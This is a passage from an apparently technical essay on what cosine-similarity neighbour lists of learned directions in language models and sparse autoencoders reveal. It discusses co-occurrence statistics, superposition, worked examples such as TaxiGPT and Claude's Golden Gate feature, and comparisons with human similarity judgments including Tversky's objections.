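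Size may not be the cause, however. The larger SAE could use 128 features per text and the smaller one only 64, and a tight limit also encourages mixed features, because one can take the place of two separate features. In a related experiment, the general "a" feature disappeared at middle sizes and returned at large ones, but this pattern did not appear when the smaller SAEs had the same limit as the largest. A fair comparison of the cosines would use the same limit for both SAEs.

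A larger dictionary doesn't settle the angles either. Suppose feature c, such as "cat", is active only when a more general feature p is. Write z for their activations. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

$$z_p\,p+z_c\,c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,p+z_c\,(c-\lambda p)$$

Both sides give the same reconstruction and have the same features active on the same inputs. But if p and c are orthogonal and λ = 1, the cosine between the general and the specific direction falls from 0 to −0.71. The cosine between two specific directions that both shift this way rises from 0 to 0.5. TopK training does not favor one λ over another, which is the same problem as with the recommender. Peng and colleagues accept that directions are not unique under such hierarchies and claim only that the pattern of activity is unique.

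### One curved feature, many vectors

Some concepts vary continuously, like the day of the year or the hue of a colour, and a network may represent them along a curve. An SAE can approximate the curve with several latents, each covering a short stretch. If n latents cover a circle evenly, adjacent ones have a cosine of cos(360°/n), which is 0.87 for 12 latents and 0.998 for 100. With 100, each latent's ten nearest neighbours all have cosines above 0.95 with it. A latent's list of nearest neighbours then consists of pieces of one concept, and the number of pieces depends on the size of the dictionary.

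*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* warns that in one regime an SAE can use so many latents to tile curved feature manifolds that it learns far fewer features than it has latents. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The nearest pairs of latents that the paper followed up in *Gemma Scope* were dead, so they can't be tiling a manifold.

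A curve can also be present without any close neighbours. Peng and colleagues embedded the 366 dates of the year and took the activations of twelve features related to months. These activations traced out a ring-like structure because features for successive months overlap in when they are active. The calculation did not use the features' decoder vectors, which could have been at right angles to one another. Plotting the activations is therefore a better way to look for a curved feature than reading the cosines.

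### Encoder and decoder cosines

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defends the cosine between decoder vectors as the right measure of redundancy, meaning that two features encode the same concept. It argues that encoders act as gates, and also that training already removes pairs of features with the same encoder. Such features are active on the same inputs by the same amount f, so their combined output is f·d₁ + f·d₂ = f·(d₁ + d₂). One feature with the summed decoder can replace both with a lower sparsity penalty, but the usual training loss does not directly remove two features with the same decoder.

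A high cosine between two features' decoder vectors doesn't show that one of the features is redundant. If the decoders match but the encoders differ, the two features together contribute (f₁ + f₂)·d to the reconstruction, where f₁ and f₂ are their activations and d is the shared decoder vector. In general, no single encoder can compute f₁ + f₂, so deleting either feature loses information.

The paper's measurements support this. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.7, the average encoder similarity was 0.43 for the features that contribute most to the total activation, and 0.66 for the rest. In 21.5% of decoder-aligned pairs, the two features were active at largely separate positions. One pair, from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, has a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. One feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". In the sample,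 the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. The paper calls this sharding, and shows that adding either decoder vector has similar effects on the output, even though the features are largely active at different positions.

Decoder cosine also tracked meaning only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between the decoder cosine of two features and the similarity of their written explanations. These explanations are based on the texts that activate a feature, and the encoder determines which texts those are, so one would expect a low correlation if the decoder measures something else.

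The decoder cosine directly measures whether two features write in the same direction. A claim that they are duplicates should also be based on the encoder cosine and the overlap in activity, which for this pair is 7 out of 366 positions, or 2%.

### What to report with a cosine

A neighbour list of learned directions should come with at least five pieces of information:

- **Seeds:** for an SAE or another trained dictionary, how many runs there were, and which of the listed features recur at what threshold.
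- **Halves:** for a direction estimated from examples, how well its two halves agree after all corrections, and the cosines across halves.
- **Layer:** the layer and token positions, and whether the list looks similar one or two layers away.
- **Dictionary size:** the number of latents and the limit on active features, with a list from a second size if one exists.
- **Shared data:** any texts, templates or comparison sets that went into more than one direction.

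For the bridge vector, this can take just a few lines. Suppose the "ferry" vector has a cross-half cosine of 0.52 with it at layer 20, the cosines between each vector's own halves are 0.81 and 0.74, and the comparison texts are separate. The corrected cosine would then be 0.67.

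## What neighbouring directions have in common

Suppose "ferry" has passed every check so far. Its cosine with the bridge vector is well above that of matched random pairs, it appears on few other lists, and fresh data give the same two directions. The similarity must then have a cause. Ferries and bridges both carry people across water, the same articles tend to mention both, and the same words may follow both names. A neighbour list alone doesn't show which of these relations explains the similarity, and each would justify a different conclusion about the network.

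### Three neighbourhoods in Claude

Neighbour lists owe much of their appeal to three examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues chose features for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict, and found the features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with each. They used dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features and drew each neighbourhood as a flat map. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lay closer to the bridge feature than those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, and features for the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye lay further away still. Anthropic's public summary also lists the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo* as neighbours. Anthropic concludes that the layout matches human notions of similarity "at least somewhat".

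These neighbours are related to the central feature in different ways. A basketball team, a governor and a film are nothing like a bridge, but people associate them with the same part of California. The Isle of Skye has no link with San Francisco but, like the bridge, is a tourist destination. The map around immunology has a separate cluster for legal and social immunity, which are connected to immunity from disease mainly by the word. All of these count as "related", so a reader who accepts any such connection will find few lists that look wrong.

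Templeton and colleagues judged relatedness by inspection. They chose the three features themselves and didn't do a blind comparison of the neighbours with other features. The examples therefore show that cosine neighbourhoods can be meaningful, but not how often they are or which relation is most common.

A feature's label can also be broader than what the feature responds to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive in most passages rated highly relevant to their concepts. The transit feature, for example, didn't respond to a discussion of tunnel-boring machines. Another feature,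 which favours text very close to the word "brain", was often active where the brain sciences feature was not. Two neighbouring features can thus cover different parts of one topic, so someone who compares only their labels may misjudge how they are related.

### Words that keep the same company

The oldest explanation of such neighbourhoods requires only counts of which words occur near which. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would by chance:

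$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that a word and a context occur together as often as chance would predict, and a PMI of 2 means they do so about seven times as often. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling, the form of word2vec described earlier, implicitly factorizes a table of PMI values, so the dot product of a word's vector and a context's vector approximates the matching entry in the table.

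*Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives a short derivation. Let x be the dot product for one pair, #(w,c) the number of times the pair occurs, N the total number of pairs, and k the number of random contexts drawn for each real one. The part of the objective that involves this pair is

$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{N}\,\log\sigma(-x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

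The first term covers the real pairs and the second the random ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

which is the PMI minus a constant. This step treats every dot product as free to take its own value. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, Levy and Goldberg's proof therefore assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words, though later work relaxes the assumption. Real word vectors have a few hundred dimensions and can only approximate the table. GloVe factorizes a similar table, of the logarithms of the counts, according to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018).

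Each word's row in the table is a profile of the company it keeps. Take four contexts, "water", "weather", "spicy" and "ice", and the following invented PMI values:

| | water | weather | spicy | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cold | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| chilli | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The rows for "hot" and "cold" have a dot product of 8 and lengths of √12, so their cosine is 8/12 = 0.67. For "hot" and "chilli" the cosine is 6/(√12 × 3) = 0.58. "Cold" has a higher cosine with "hot" than "chilli" does because people talk about hot and cold water or weather in much the same way. Two words don't need to occur together to have similar rows. "Colour" and "color" seldom appear in the same text, but their rows are nearly the same.

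The table determines dot products between words and contexts, but not those between two words. Word2vec's usual loss doesn't penalise the vectors' lengths, so the angles between words are as free as those between items in Steck's first recommender. Two words with identical rows must still have identical vectors, provided the context vectors span the space. The account is therefore most reliable for near-duplicates such as "colour" and "color". Whether "cold" or "chilli" is the nearer neighbour depends partly on which of the equivalent solutions training reaches.

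A similar argument applies to the last layer of a language model. The score of a token is, up to a constant for each context, the logarithm of its probability in that context, and

$$\log P(w\mid \text{context})=\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{context})+\log P(w)$$

*PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger, 2016) used this connection to train language models with word2vec's objective. The models predicted text about as well as models trained with a standard alternative. In such a model, two tokens have similar output vectors if they fit the same contexts, and two hidden states are similar if the same tokens are likely to come next. Unless the output layer has a separate constant for each token, the vectors must also encode log P(w), so word frequency can affect the angles between them.

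### Why the months form a circle

The co-occurrence account can also explain the shape of a whole neighbourhood. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry in text, in which how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this symmetry governs the geometry of word embedding models and derives the resulting shapes. Its predictions also match large text-embedding models and language models.

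Four seasons are enough to see how it works. Suppose each season has a PMI of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite one. The row for winter is then (2, 1, 0, 1), and each later season's row is the same list moved one place to the right. Every column averages 1, and subtracting that leaves

$$(1,0,-1,0),\quad (0,1,0,-1),\quad (-1,0,1,0),\quad (0,-1,0,1)$$

These four points are the corners of a square, with the seasons in order around it. Winter is at right angles to spring and autumn and directly opposite summer. With twelve months and a similar pattern of counts, the months form a circle when plotted along the main directions of variation.

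Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that mentions two months, and the circle persisted as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They prove that this happens when an underlying variable controls the co-occurrences. For months, that variable is probably the time of year. "Snow" occurs with December and January, and "beach" with July and August, even when no sentence contains two months. To rule out a rival explanation based on context, one therefore has to compare two concepts' whole co-occurrence profiles, not just show that the concepts rarely occur together.

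### When overlap helps

A language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this interference can be useful when the features tend to be active together. This could explain why related features cluster, which is puzzling under the standard view that interference is noise, to be kept low by placing directions as far apart as possible.

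They tested the idea on a small model for which the true features are known. Each input is a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. An autoencoder compresses this list f into m numbers, Wf, and then tries to recover it. Word i has the direction wᵢ, a column of W, and its reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

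The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from every other word that is present, weighted by how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ. If the other words are unrelated to word i, the sum is noise, and a negative bias bᵢ together with the ReLU can filter it out. But if "December" is usually present when "Christmas" is, a positive overlap usually raises the score for "Christmas" when that word is present.

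With only one dimension available for these two words and no biases, the words can point the same way, each with length 1/√2, or in opposite directions, each with length 1. The table gives the squared error of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cosine | Both words present | Only one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite directions | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, each word contributes half of its own signal and half of the other's, so both signals are exact when both words occur. In the second, the signals cancel when both words occur, but the ReLU removes the interference when only one does. Among texts with at least one of the words, let q be the share with both. The average error is then 0.5(1 − q) for the first arrangement and 2q for the second, so the shared direction is better when q is above 0.2. The same two words can therefore be nearest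 neighbours or exact opposites, depending on how often they occur together.

Weight decay shifts the balance further towards overlap, because the squared lengths add up to 1 in the first arrangement and 2 in the second. If every text contains at least one of the words and the lengths stay fixed, a penalty of 0.25 times that sum lowers the break-even point from 0.2 to 0.1. More generally, according to Prieto and colleagues, filtering out interference needs a total squared length of about one for each feature, while projecting the data onto its m main directions of variation needs a total of only m.

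The same data can produce different neighbourhoods depending on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, where adjacent features tended to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions also formed a ring, so each feature's neighbours were the features that tended to be active with it. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder put the features in opposite pairs instead of a ring. With 12, each feature's direction was at right angles to all the others.

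The change was less abrupt with real text. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, a two-dimensional map of the word directions showed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, and adding weight decay restored them. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, and Prieto and colleagues judged them by eye, but they also measured the overlap within two groups of words directly. As the number of dimensions grew, the twelve months became nearly orthogonal, while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. With that many dimensions, a neighbour list would show the order of the numerals but hardly anything about the months, although the autoencoder represents both.

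Overlap between directions can help these models reconstruct their input. "Beatles" is too rare to have a direction nearly to itself. Given "Beatles" alone, the autoencoder recovers almost nothing, but in 81% of the test samples that contain the word, the surrounding words improve the reconstruction. The surnames of the band's members follow the same pattern. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, "Christmas" and "summer" lie near the months they occur with, and the contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

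A bag-of-words autoencoder is far simpler than a language model. It ignores word order, predicts nothing, and uses the same directions for reading and writing. The only information it has about words is which ones appear in the same stretch of text, so its clusters show that apparent categories of meaning can come from that information alone. Finding similar clusters in a language model therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned anything more.

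### How far the data determine the angles

If correlations in the data shape the angles, stronger correlations should make the angles more similar across models trained from different random starting weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input contains varying amounts of evidence for several classes, and the network must identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into too few dimensions. They trained ten networks for each setting, computed the cosines between all the class vectors in each network, and correlated these cosines between networks.

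In the uncorrelated data, evidence for each class was independent. In the paired data, classes came in pairs that were active together. In the global data, the classes formed a ring, and nearby classes tended to be active together.

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
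| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Nothing in the uncorrelated data distinguishes one pair of classes from another, so the expected correlation is near zero. The 0.17 is therefore best treated as the measurement's baseline. At that level, neighbours depend mostly on the starting weights, while under global correlation another network would have nearly the same neighbours. These are vectors that the network itself uses, but the features of a sparse autoencoder can still vary with its width and seed.

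The paired classes complicate the co-occurrence account. Classes that were active together ended up at right angles, whereas words that occurred together in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder moved closer. The difference probably comes from the task. Suppose two classes have unit vectors with cosine c and evidence a₁ and a₂. If no other class is active, the difference between their scores is

$$(a_1+c\,a_2)-(a_2+c\,a_1)=(1-c)(a_1-a_2)$$

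A cosine of 0.5 would halve the difference that decides the answer. Opposite directions would double it, but when both classes had strong evidence, their contributions would cancel and a third class could win. A right angle avoids both problems. The autoencoder only has to indicate that both words are present, and overlap helps with that. Predicting whether two concepts' directions will be close therefore requires knowing both whether the concepts occur together and whether the network performs better by distinguishing them.

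### A city where the truth is known

Directions can be neighbours for reasons other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle, using pairs of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, accounting for 98% of the variance. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. Nearby cities have similar values along these directions because the task requires subtracting coordinates.

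TaxiGPT, a transformer trained to continue random taxi rides through Manhattan, lets researchers compare rival explanations directly. It predicts the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) computed a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by taking the average hidden state there and subtracting the average over all intersections. They know exactly where each intersection is and which moves are legal there, so they don't have to judge from labels whether two neighbouring directions are related.

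Two intersections could have neighbouring directions because they are close on the map, and therefore likely to occur in the same rides, or because they allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical sets of legal moves and found that the second relation was stronger. The nearest neighbour of an intersection's direction belonged to the same group in 61.0% of cases. Chance would give about 1% if the groups were equal in size, but considerably more if a few groups were large, so interpreting the 61% requires the actual chance rate.

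Location still matters among pairs with the same legal moves. The closest 20% on the map had a mean cosine of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the 20% farthest apart. Beckmann and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the directions into 104 clusters and measured how well these matched each explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.574 against legal moves and 0.192 against areas of the map.

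Another reported figure is inflated. For 91.4% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group, but the group's average includes the direction being scored. If 4,516 random directions in 1,600 dimensions were divided into 104 equal groups, each would have a cosine of about 0.15 with its own group's average simply because it is part of that average. Its cosine with another group's average would rarely exceed 0.08, so nearly all the directions would pass the test. The inflation can't account for the whole result, because the real directions occupy a smaller subspace, where chance cosines are larger, and a model of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths scored only 41.1%. Leaving each direction out of its own group's average would remove the inflation.

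Looking only at neighbours also misses information that the directions contain. At layer 6, a linear readout explained 98.8% of the variance in latitude and longitude for held-out intersections, compared with about half in an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues measured the cosines at layer 18, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who looked only at neighbours would conclude that TaxiGPT mainly sorts intersections by legal moves, and might never check whether it also represents their locations.

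The balance between the two relations can also change during training. In a narrower version of the model, the directions encoded legal moves before they reliably distinguished individual intersections. The grouping by legal moves grew early, then weakened as the directions for different intersections moved apart. It makes sense that this relation comes first, because predicting legal moves lowers the training loss.

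### Decoder vectors and joint activity

If the co-occurrence account is right, SAE features with similar decoder vectors should be active together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares decoder cosine with the similarity of the features' activations for GPT-2, using one dictionary of 768 features and another of 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures had a coefficient of determination of 0.87, meaning that each accounts for 87% of the variance in the other.

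This agreement is limited evidence about neighbour lists. Each pair takes one feature from each dictionary, and many of the closest pairs, such as one with a cosine of 0.99, are probably two copies of the same feature. Copies are active on the same tokens whatever the reason for their direction. Within a single dictionary, the *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measurements described earlier count against such agreement, with more than a fifth of decoder-aligned pairs active at largely separate positions.

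The result also depends on what counts as "together". The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz may both be active in the same travel guide but never on the same word. Suppose each is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and both are active in 40. We would expect one such passage by chance, so the PMI across passages is log 40, or about 3.7. If the features never share a token, counting by token would show no joint activity. This is a reason to count at several ranges, such as the token, the sentence and the whole passage.

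### Testing rival explanations

You can find out which relation the neighbours share by measuring each candidate separately and seeing which best predicts the list of neighbours. Five relations are worth trying for almost any collection of concepts. For each one, the last column gives a pair of words or phrases that have that relation but few of the others.

| Explanation | How to measure it | A pair that isolates it |
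|---|---|---|
| Shared context | Similarity of PMI profiles, or joint activity within passages | "bridge" and "toll" |
| Shared next output | Overlap between the tokens that follow each concept in text | "Golden Gate" and "Brooklyn", both before "Bridge" |
| Spelling | Number of single-letter edits that turn one label into the other | "bridge" and "bride" |
| Frequency | Difference between the logarithms of how often they occur | "bridge" and an unrelated word that is equally common |
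| Meaning | Ratings by people who haven't seen the cosines, or a dictionary | "bridge" and French "pont" |

Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are useful extra cases, because they share contexts but people rate them as dissimilar in meaning.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, provide ready-made measures for spelling and next output. They multiply a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to score every token, then take the ten tokens the feature promotes most and compute how similar their spellings are. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen", which share a meaning. Another promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh", which mainly share letters. To check that the lists reflect real effects, they also switch features off. In 88–100% of comparisons, switching off a feature changed the score of its top token more than switching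 off a control feature of matched size did.

The appropriate measure depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers promote a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half do in the final layer. Early features are easier to describe by the input tokens that their encoders match. Neighbours in early layers may therefore share spelling or word identity, while those in late layers may promote similar output tokens.

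Token scores computed from decoder vectors can't independently explain decoder cosines, because two nearly identical decoder vectors have nearly identical products with the output matrix, whatever made the vectors similar. The table therefore bases next output on the tokens that actually follow in text. Ratings of meaning should be independent too, so whoever makes them shouldn't see the neighbour list first.

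The explanations also overlap, because concepts with similar meanings usually share contexts. Suppose a researcher has 300 concept vectors and finds the ten nearest neighbours of each. The table uses invented data to show what share of the pairs of each kind are neighbours.

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar contexts | 30% | 22% |
| Different contexts | 4% | 1% |

If 80% of the pairs with similar meanings share contexts, but only 5% of the other pairs do, then 25% of the pairs with similar meanings are neighbours, compared with 2% of the others. Most of this twelvefold difference comes from shared contexts. Similar meaning raises the neighbour rate only from 22% to 30% among pairs that share contexts, and from 1% to 4% among pairs that don't. Sharing contexts has a much larger effect, whether or not the meanings are similar. The comparison of near and far intersections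 in TaxiGPT works in the same way. With five explanations, a regression that includes all of them can replace the table, as long as it predicts the neighbours of concepts that weren't used to fit it.

Most of the 44,850 pairs among 300 vectors are unrelated by any measure, so an explanation can correlate well with the cosine over all pairs and still predict the nearest neighbours badly. It is better to count how many of each vector's ten nearest neighbours the explanation picks out. Ordinary significance tests will also be far too optimistic, because each vector takes part in 299 pairs and so the pairs aren't independent. Shuffling which concept belongs to which vector, and repeating the analysis many times, shows how well an explanation would do by chance.

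Shared context might predict nearly all of the bridge vector's neighbours, with meaning adding little. "Ferry" would then be on the list for the same reason as "toll", and the list would be better described as things that texts about bridges mention than as ways of crossing water. If the earlier checks have ruled out an artifact, a neighbour that none of the five explanations predicts deserves a closer look. It may reflect something that the network's task requires and that nobody thought to measure. Someone who had only counted words, for example, would have missed the coordinates of cities.

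## How neighbourhoods compare with human judgments

If "toll" appears on the neighbour list for "bridge", a person could reasonably call it a good neighbour because the two are related, or a bad one because they are not similar. Before asking whether people agree with a neighbour list, a researcher has to decide whether to ask them about relatedness or similarity.

### Similarity and relatedness

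Two things are similar if they are the same kind of thing, like a coast and a shore, and related, or associated, if they merely go together, like clothes and a closet. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) provides 999 word pairs for testing models on similarity alone. Each pair also has a separate score for how strongly people associate the two words, so researchers can check whether a model's cosines follow similarity or association. The best models of 2014 scored well below the level of agreement between people on SimLex-999, although automatic methods had already matched that level on older test sets.

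People rate the same words differently for similarity and association. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) collected both kinds of rating for 48 emotion words. Scores of 0 were more common for similarity, and high scores were more common for association. The difference is extreme for opposites such as "hot" and "cold", which people associate strongly but rate as dissimilar. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites evidence that embeddings predict both association and similarity, so a good correlation with one set of ratings doesn't show whether a word is on a neighbour list because of similarity or association.

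About 50 people rated each pair in SimLex-999 on a scale from 0 to 7, and *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives the correlation between raters as 0.67. A model can score higher than that because it is compared with the average of the 50 ratings, which is much more reliable than one person's rating. The formula for pooling estimates in the section on reliability gives that average a reliability of 0.99, so a perfect model could score close to 1. One person's ratings would correlate with the average at about √0.67 ≈ 0.82, which is the fairer benchmark for a claim that a model does as well as a human.

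### Asking people and scoring their answers

Researchers mostly collect judgments in four ways.

| Task | What each person does | Similarity of two items | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives a pair a number | The average rating | People use the scale differently |
| Odd one out | Picks the item that fits least among three | How often people keep the two together | The third item affects the choice |
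| Two pairs | Picks the more similar of two pairs | Only an order, no number | Ordering many pairs takes many choices |
| Free sorting | Puts cards into piles | The share of people who put both in one pile | Piles hide degrees of similarity |

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of objects. The largest odd-one-out collection covers 1,854 everyday objects from a database called THINGS, which allow about 1.06 billion triplets. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, which is less than 0.5% of that number. The collectors filled in the rest by fitting a vector to each object so that the vectors reproduced people's choices. The "human" similarities in such a study are therefore the output of a model, with its own number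 of dimensions and assumptions.

The simplest way to score a model is to rank pairs of items by cosine and by human judgment, then correlate the two rankings. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this for every pair among n items. It correlates the model's n(n − 1)/2 similarities with those from people, so 100 items give 4,950 pairs.

RSA can also start from ratings of single items, and its result can differ from how closely the ratings themselves agree. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how sentimental a sentence is, and put the same questions to language models. They correlated the human and model ratings directly, and then correlated the distances between sentences. GPT-4 matched people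 fairly well on both measures, while a small Llama model's distances between sarcastic sentences correlated at 0.007 with the human distances. But some of the gap between the two scores arises because the direct comparison first averaged the ratings over all the sentences of a type, which removes the differences between sentences that RSA measures.

Both scores cover all the pairs, so, like the correlations in the previous section, they can be high even when the nearest neighbours are poor. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses a measure that fits the question better, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two tables have in common:

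$$\text{overlap}_k(i)=\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{model}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{people}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Neighbourhood overlap has been used to compare hidden states with reference tables, including tables of a language model's own word associations. A table of human judgments can be used instead. If each list contains an item's k nearest neighbours among n items, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for lists of ten among 1,000 concepts.

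### Tversky's objections

All of these comparisons assume that human similarity judgments resemble closeness in a space. The psychologist Amos Tversky disputed this in *Features of Similarity* (1977). He argued that people compare lists of features, and that their judgments break the rules that any distance must satisfy.

One of the rules is symmetry. Given the choice between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea", 66 of 69 people preferred the first. Tversky then had two groups of 77 people rate the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. He explained this with what he called the contrast model. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

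$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

where f measures how salient a set of features is. People concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so its own features count for more (α > β). Suppose North Korea has two features that China lacks, China has eight that North Korea lacks, and they share five. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 0.8 = 3.2, and that of China to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.8. A cosine has the same value in both directions.

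This asymmetry in ratings has been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to do so with 84 students and pairs of animals and countries, including five of Tversky's own pairs. When the list contained only animals and countries, the average rating for animals was 4.88 on a nine-point scale in both directions. For countries it was 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. Rating asymmetries appeared only in a later experiment in which the same people rated both directions. Tversky also accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts. The symmetry of cosine is therefore probably a minor source of error when comparing it with human ratings.

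The effect of context is harder to dismiss. Tversky asked 35 people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and asked another 35 the same question with Norway in place of Poland.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Austria's nearest neighbour changed even though Sweden and Hungary stayed the same. Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, but the effect also appeared when people ranked all the options, where votes can't split in this way. The shift in this example was larger than most; the average over 20 such sets was 9 percentage points.

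People also don't treat difference as the reverse of similarity. In one group, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group, 70% judged the two Germanies more different than Ceylon and Nepal. The subjects knew many features that the two Germanies shared and many that distinguished them, so both answers make sense if people weigh shared features more heavily when they look for similarity. Cosines can't reproduce this pattern, because the pair with the higher cosine always has the smaller angle.

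Tversky's last example concerns the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so if two pairs that share a member both have a cosine of c, the remaining pair has a cosine of at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.9 this minimum is 0.62, so a space that gave the first two pairs such high cosines would also have to place Jamaica and Russia close together. For c = 0.7 it is −0.02, which rules out hardly anything. The objection therefore matters for tight neighbourhoods and for spaces where a shared offset has raised all the cosines.

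### Hubs in human data

In 1986, Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson found that in human similarity data, the name of a category, such as "fruit", is often the nearest neighbour of many of its members. Some hubs therefore reflect how people judge similarity, so a correction that removes every hub would make neighbour lists match human judgments less closely.

They raised this as a difficulty for maps with few dimensions. In a plane, at most five points can share a nearest neighbour without ties, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from it, so a flat map can't show "fruit" as the nearest neighbour of a dozen fruits. In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman turned this observation into a general test of whether a spatial model suits the data. The test uses the spread in how many points have each item as their nearest neighbour, which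 is the k-occurrence for k = 1. Embeddings don't have this difficulty, because hundreds of dimensions leave room for much larger hubs.

A word can also be a hub in human data without being unusually close to its neighbours. In a word-association experiment, people name the first word that comes to mind, and some words come to mind often. *Directed Random Geometric Graphs* (2018) examined the 50 largest hubs in a network of such answers and found that they were common words. Their average similarity to their neighbours was 0.359, compared with 0.354 for an arbitrary word and 0.241 for random pairs. Comparing a model with association data therefore partly rewards it for favouring frequent words. Similarity ratings are less affected because raters don't have to come up with the word.

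### Letting context and direction count

A defender of cosine similarity can answer Tversky by changing the weights, normalising over candidates, or bringing back the lengths.

Context can enter through the inner product. Suppose the first coordinate stands for being outside the Soviet bloc and the second for being in central Europe, so that Austria is (1, 1), Sweden (1, 0) and Hungary (0, 1). If the coordinates have weights w₁ and w₂, then

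$$\cos(\text{Austria},\text{Sweden})=\sqrt{\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}},\qquad \cos(\text{Austria},\text{Hungary})=\sqrt{\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}}$$

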